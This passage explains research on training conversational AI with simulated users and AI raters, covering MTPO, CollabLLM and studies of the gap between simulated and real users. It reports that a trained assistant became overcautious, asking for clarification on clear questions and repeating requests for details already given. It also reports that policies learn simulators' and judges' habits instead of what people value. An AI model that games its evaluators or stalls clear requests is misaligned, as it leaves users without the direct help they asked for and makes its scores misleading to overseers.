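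In the main experiment, the policy plays a teacher explaining a topic to a simulated student. The student may prefer discussion, lectures or hands-on work, and the teacher doesn't know which. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote the example conversations and supplied the labels. The researchers fine-tuned small models, with 770 million or 3 billion parameters, to play the teacher and the student.

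They also used RLHF to train two teachers on labels for single turns. For one, the rater judged how each of two responses would affect the rest of the lesson; for the other, the simulator continued the lesson from each response and the rater compared the results. With a smaller model as judge, the best version of MTPO beat the first teacher in 65% of comparisons, the second in 63%, and a teacher trained on whole conversations with an ordinary reward model in 59%. With Gemini Ultra as judge, its win rate against the teacher trained on whole conversations was 71% for the smaller models and 86% for the larger ones.

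That best version generates its conversations from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. Shani and colleagues suspect that the mixture helps by keeping the two conversations in a pair different enough for a label to be informative. A narrow policy also makes pairs of single responses too similar to label informatively.

In a second experiment, a simulated dealer tried to sell a car for as much as possible. MTPO trained on preferences reached an average reward of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for RLHF with a learned reward model and 58.4 for reinforcement learning directly on the sale price. Preferences between whole conversations can therefore be enough to replace a numerical reward, at least when a program generates the preferences from the prices.

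### Playing out the future

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated user to estimate a response's value before the conversation ends. The program generates three continuations for each candidate response, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user for up to two more turns. It scores each continuation by adding task success to a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, then subtracting a penalty for length. The response's reward is the average of these scores.

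Three continuations are too few for a reliable estimate when simulated users reply randomly. In the example of the clarifying question, there is a 42% chance that all three simulated users leave, which would make the question look worthless. It would take about 300 continuations for the standard error to fall to half the question's true advantage of 0.25. Fewer may be enough in practice if real differences are larger or simulated replies are more predictable, but a simulator that is too predictable has its own problems.

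The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated writing, coding and mathematics conversations. After online DPO, the model solved 13% of coding problems and 16.5% of mathematics problems, compared with 11% and 12.5% for the same model prompted to ask questions. The headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is a relative gain averaged over three tasks. The engagement rating rose much more, from 62 to 92 on the writing task, but the training reward included a similar rating.

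Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a document with one of the assistants. User satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and people took 10.4% less time. Training with a simulated user evidently taught the model something that people value.

Training with a simulated user may also have taught the model to treat users' requests as vague. The simulated user was prompted to make vague or incomplete demands early in the conversation. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant also complained that it had asked for information they had already given.

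### What a simulated user saves

Wu and colleagues paid participants $10 per conversation. Conversations lasted 28 minutes on average and had at least eight turns, so each turn cost at most $1.25. Their training set for the writing task contains 500 conversations, with 2,303 turns in total. If the program compared two candidate responses at each turn and played out three continuations of two turns for each candidate, it needed about 27,600 simulated user turns. Paying people $1.25 for each of those turns would have cost nearly $35,000.

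A simulated user costs less than a person, and a program can also return it to the same point in a conversation and try a different response. A person would remember the first response, so comparing two continuations would require two people, who would also differ in other ways.

### Learning the simulator's habits

A policy trained with a simulated user learns whatever works on that user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much of what the policy learns carries over to people. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with each of four simulated users and kept everything else fixed, including the two language models that scored each conversation from 0 to 10.

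Three of the simulators used a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to act as a user. The simplest received only a general instruction and a goal. Another began with a real user's first message, and a third was given a personality, such as an impatient one. The researchers made the fourth simulator by fine-tuning the same model on messages that people had sent to chatbots, taken from the public WildChat collection.

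The first two columns of scores below come from the judges used in training, rescaled to 100. The "unfamiliar simulator" is a fifth simulator, fine-tuned on later conversations and not used to train any assistant. The last two columns give win rates against the untrained assistant. WildBench uses other language models to judge answers to real requests, and the final column comes from people who worked with two assistants side by side on a writing task.

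| Simulated user in training | Score with the simplest simulator | Score with an unfamiliar simulator | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Simplest role-play | 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 87.6 | 74.7 | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-play with a personality | 87.6 | 76.8 | 61.3% | Not tested |
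| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the simplest simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only about half the time. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did as well with the simplest simulator and much better with the others. People preferred it to the assistant trained with simple role-play 57.3% of the time. The study had 283 participants, and the margins of error on these win rates are about four points.

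Testing an assistant on an unfamiliar simulator reveals only part of the problem. The assistant trained with simple role-play still gained 12 points in this test, but people saw no improvement. It may also have learned the judges' habits, since the same judges scored both the training and the test.

Replacing the role-playing model with larger, newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters did not significantly improve the assistant's results on WildBench. A more capable model may write more fluently without writing more like a user. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters, however, raised the win rate against the untrained assistant from 68.4% to 75.0%.

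None of these three projects learned its reward from people. Shani and colleagues used Gemini's preferences, Wu and colleagues combined task scores with a language model's rating, and Suh and colleagues used language models as judges. In the last study, people contributed to the best simulator through messages they wrote, but they judged the assistants only after training.

### Simulated users are too easy

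In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent has to change a flight or return an order. 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% of the time with the easiest.

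Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to give every detail at once, whereas a person might mention a return and leave the agent to ask for the order number, so an agent trained with simulated customers gets little practice at asking for missing details. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. A mixture of two simulators that behave differently was closer to real users than either simulator alone.

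Zhou and colleagues score how closely simulated users resemble people on an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Four models fine-tuned to imitate people or play roles scored only 47 to 67. This seems to contradict Suh and colleagues, but those four models struggled to follow the customer-service task's detailed instructions, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Fine-tuning on human messages seems to help in open conversation, where the simulator needs only a general goal, but may not be enough when it must also follow detailed instructions.

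The index also combines measures that matter for different purposes. GPT-4o's style was very unlike people's, scoring 31.5 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 87.4 between groups of people. But its success rates on easy and hard tasks were nearly as close to people's as another group's were. GPT-4o could therefore be an adequate simulated user for estimating how often an agent succeeds, but a poor one for training an agent.

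### The price and accuracy of AI labels

Language models can supply labels without simulating a user. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee and colleagues compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with training on human labels. People liked the summaries from both models about equally, and the researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

When a language model is the rater, the price of a label depends mostly on how much the model writes. If it reads 1,000 tokens, enough for a prompt and two ordinary responses, at $2 per million tokens and answers with a single token, the label costs about 0.2 cents. That is 110 to 280 times less than the earlier estimate of 22 to 56 cents for a human label. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at $10 per million, the label costs 2.2 cents, or 10 to 25 times less than a human label. At these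 prices, saving labels matters much less than it does with human raters, and generating extra candidates to save one label may cost more than the label itself.

A model's accuracy as a rater depends on what it has to judge. In the customer-service study, GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings than the people who had talked to the agent, by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% of the scale overall. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

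A rater's leniency harms preference training only when the rater is more lenient toward some responses than others, because only differences in reward matter. For example, if the rater is especially lenient toward polished text that people find robotic, training will produce more of that text.

Automatic checks can't replace raters here. τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the agent leaves the database in the expected state, and 0 otherwise. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may come from known faults in the benchmark, and a customer can't always see whether the agent followed company policy. But the reward was also nearly unrelated to how people rated the conversation itself.

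### What a simulated rater leaves out

Asghari and colleagues use a typical simulated rater. A reward model scores both responses, and the program draws the winner with the Bradley–Terry probability. The researchers chose a rater much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be complex, as people's are. But it still simulates only one rater, without fatigue effects, and its only inconsistency comes from an independent random draw for each label.

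Real raters have different preferences. Suppose 60% of them prefer short answers, by a reward difference of 2, and 40% prefer long ones, by a difference of 3. Overall, the short answer wins 55% of comparisons. If the same comparison were repeated, a simulated rater fitted to these labels would choose the same answer only about half the time, whereas a real person would do so 84% of the time on average.

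This affects how much we can learn from the labels. If ten people each give 100 labels on this question, the 1,000 labels are about as informative about the overall split as 15 labels from 15 different people. An ensemble that treats the 1,000 labels as independent would become far too confident. A simulated rater's labels really are independent, so an experiment that uses one can't reveal this mistake.

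Human raters also get tired. Suppose a rater normally identifies the better response 82% of the time but, late in a long session, answers at random on 30% of pairs. Accuracy falls to 72%, and the information in each label falls by about half, from 0.32 to 0.15 bits. Active selection might make this worse if it picks pairs that take more care to judge.

Preferences can be intransitive. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. A simulated rater built on that model would give the policy no preference among them to learn. Without the KL penalty, the policy at MTPO's equilibrium would generate each response a third of the time, because a policy that always gave the same response would lose to one of the others.

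The results of Shani and colleagues weakly suggest that the smaller of their judges was intransitive. With that judge, a teacher trained on single-turn labels beat the supervised model 84% of the time, and a teacher trained on whole conversations with a reward model beat it 79% of the time. If each teacher had a single reward, the first should win about 58% of comparisons between the two, but it won only 40%. This doesn't prove that the judge was intransitive, because averaging over many conversations can produce such a reversal even when every conversation has a fixed reward.

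### Checking the results with people

Suh and colleagues provide one of the few direct checks of simulated results. WildBench's model judges and the human participants both compared three of the same assistants and ranked them in the same order, but the differences were larger with the model judges. The assistant trained with the better simulator scored 18 points above an even split against the untrained assistant on WildBench, and 8 points above with people. The tasks also differed, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap.

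Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting a simulator's behaviour, its effect on task success and its ratings separately, because a simulator may resemble people in one of these respects but not another. Developers can use simulation for broad comparisons, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. This check should show whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions hold, and its participants should not be people whose conversations helped improve the simulator.

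A simulated rater could give the correct ranking of two methods but the wrong estimate of how many labels one saves. Testing a claim about label efficiency would therefore also require people to supply the training labels for both methods at several budgets, and other people to compare the resulting policies. For example, researchers could train one policy on 2,000 actively chosen human labels and another on 20,000 passively chosen ones. About 400 independent comparisons would measure the win rate between them to within five points. At 22 to 56 cents a label, the training labels for three runs of each method would cost $15,000 to $37,000.
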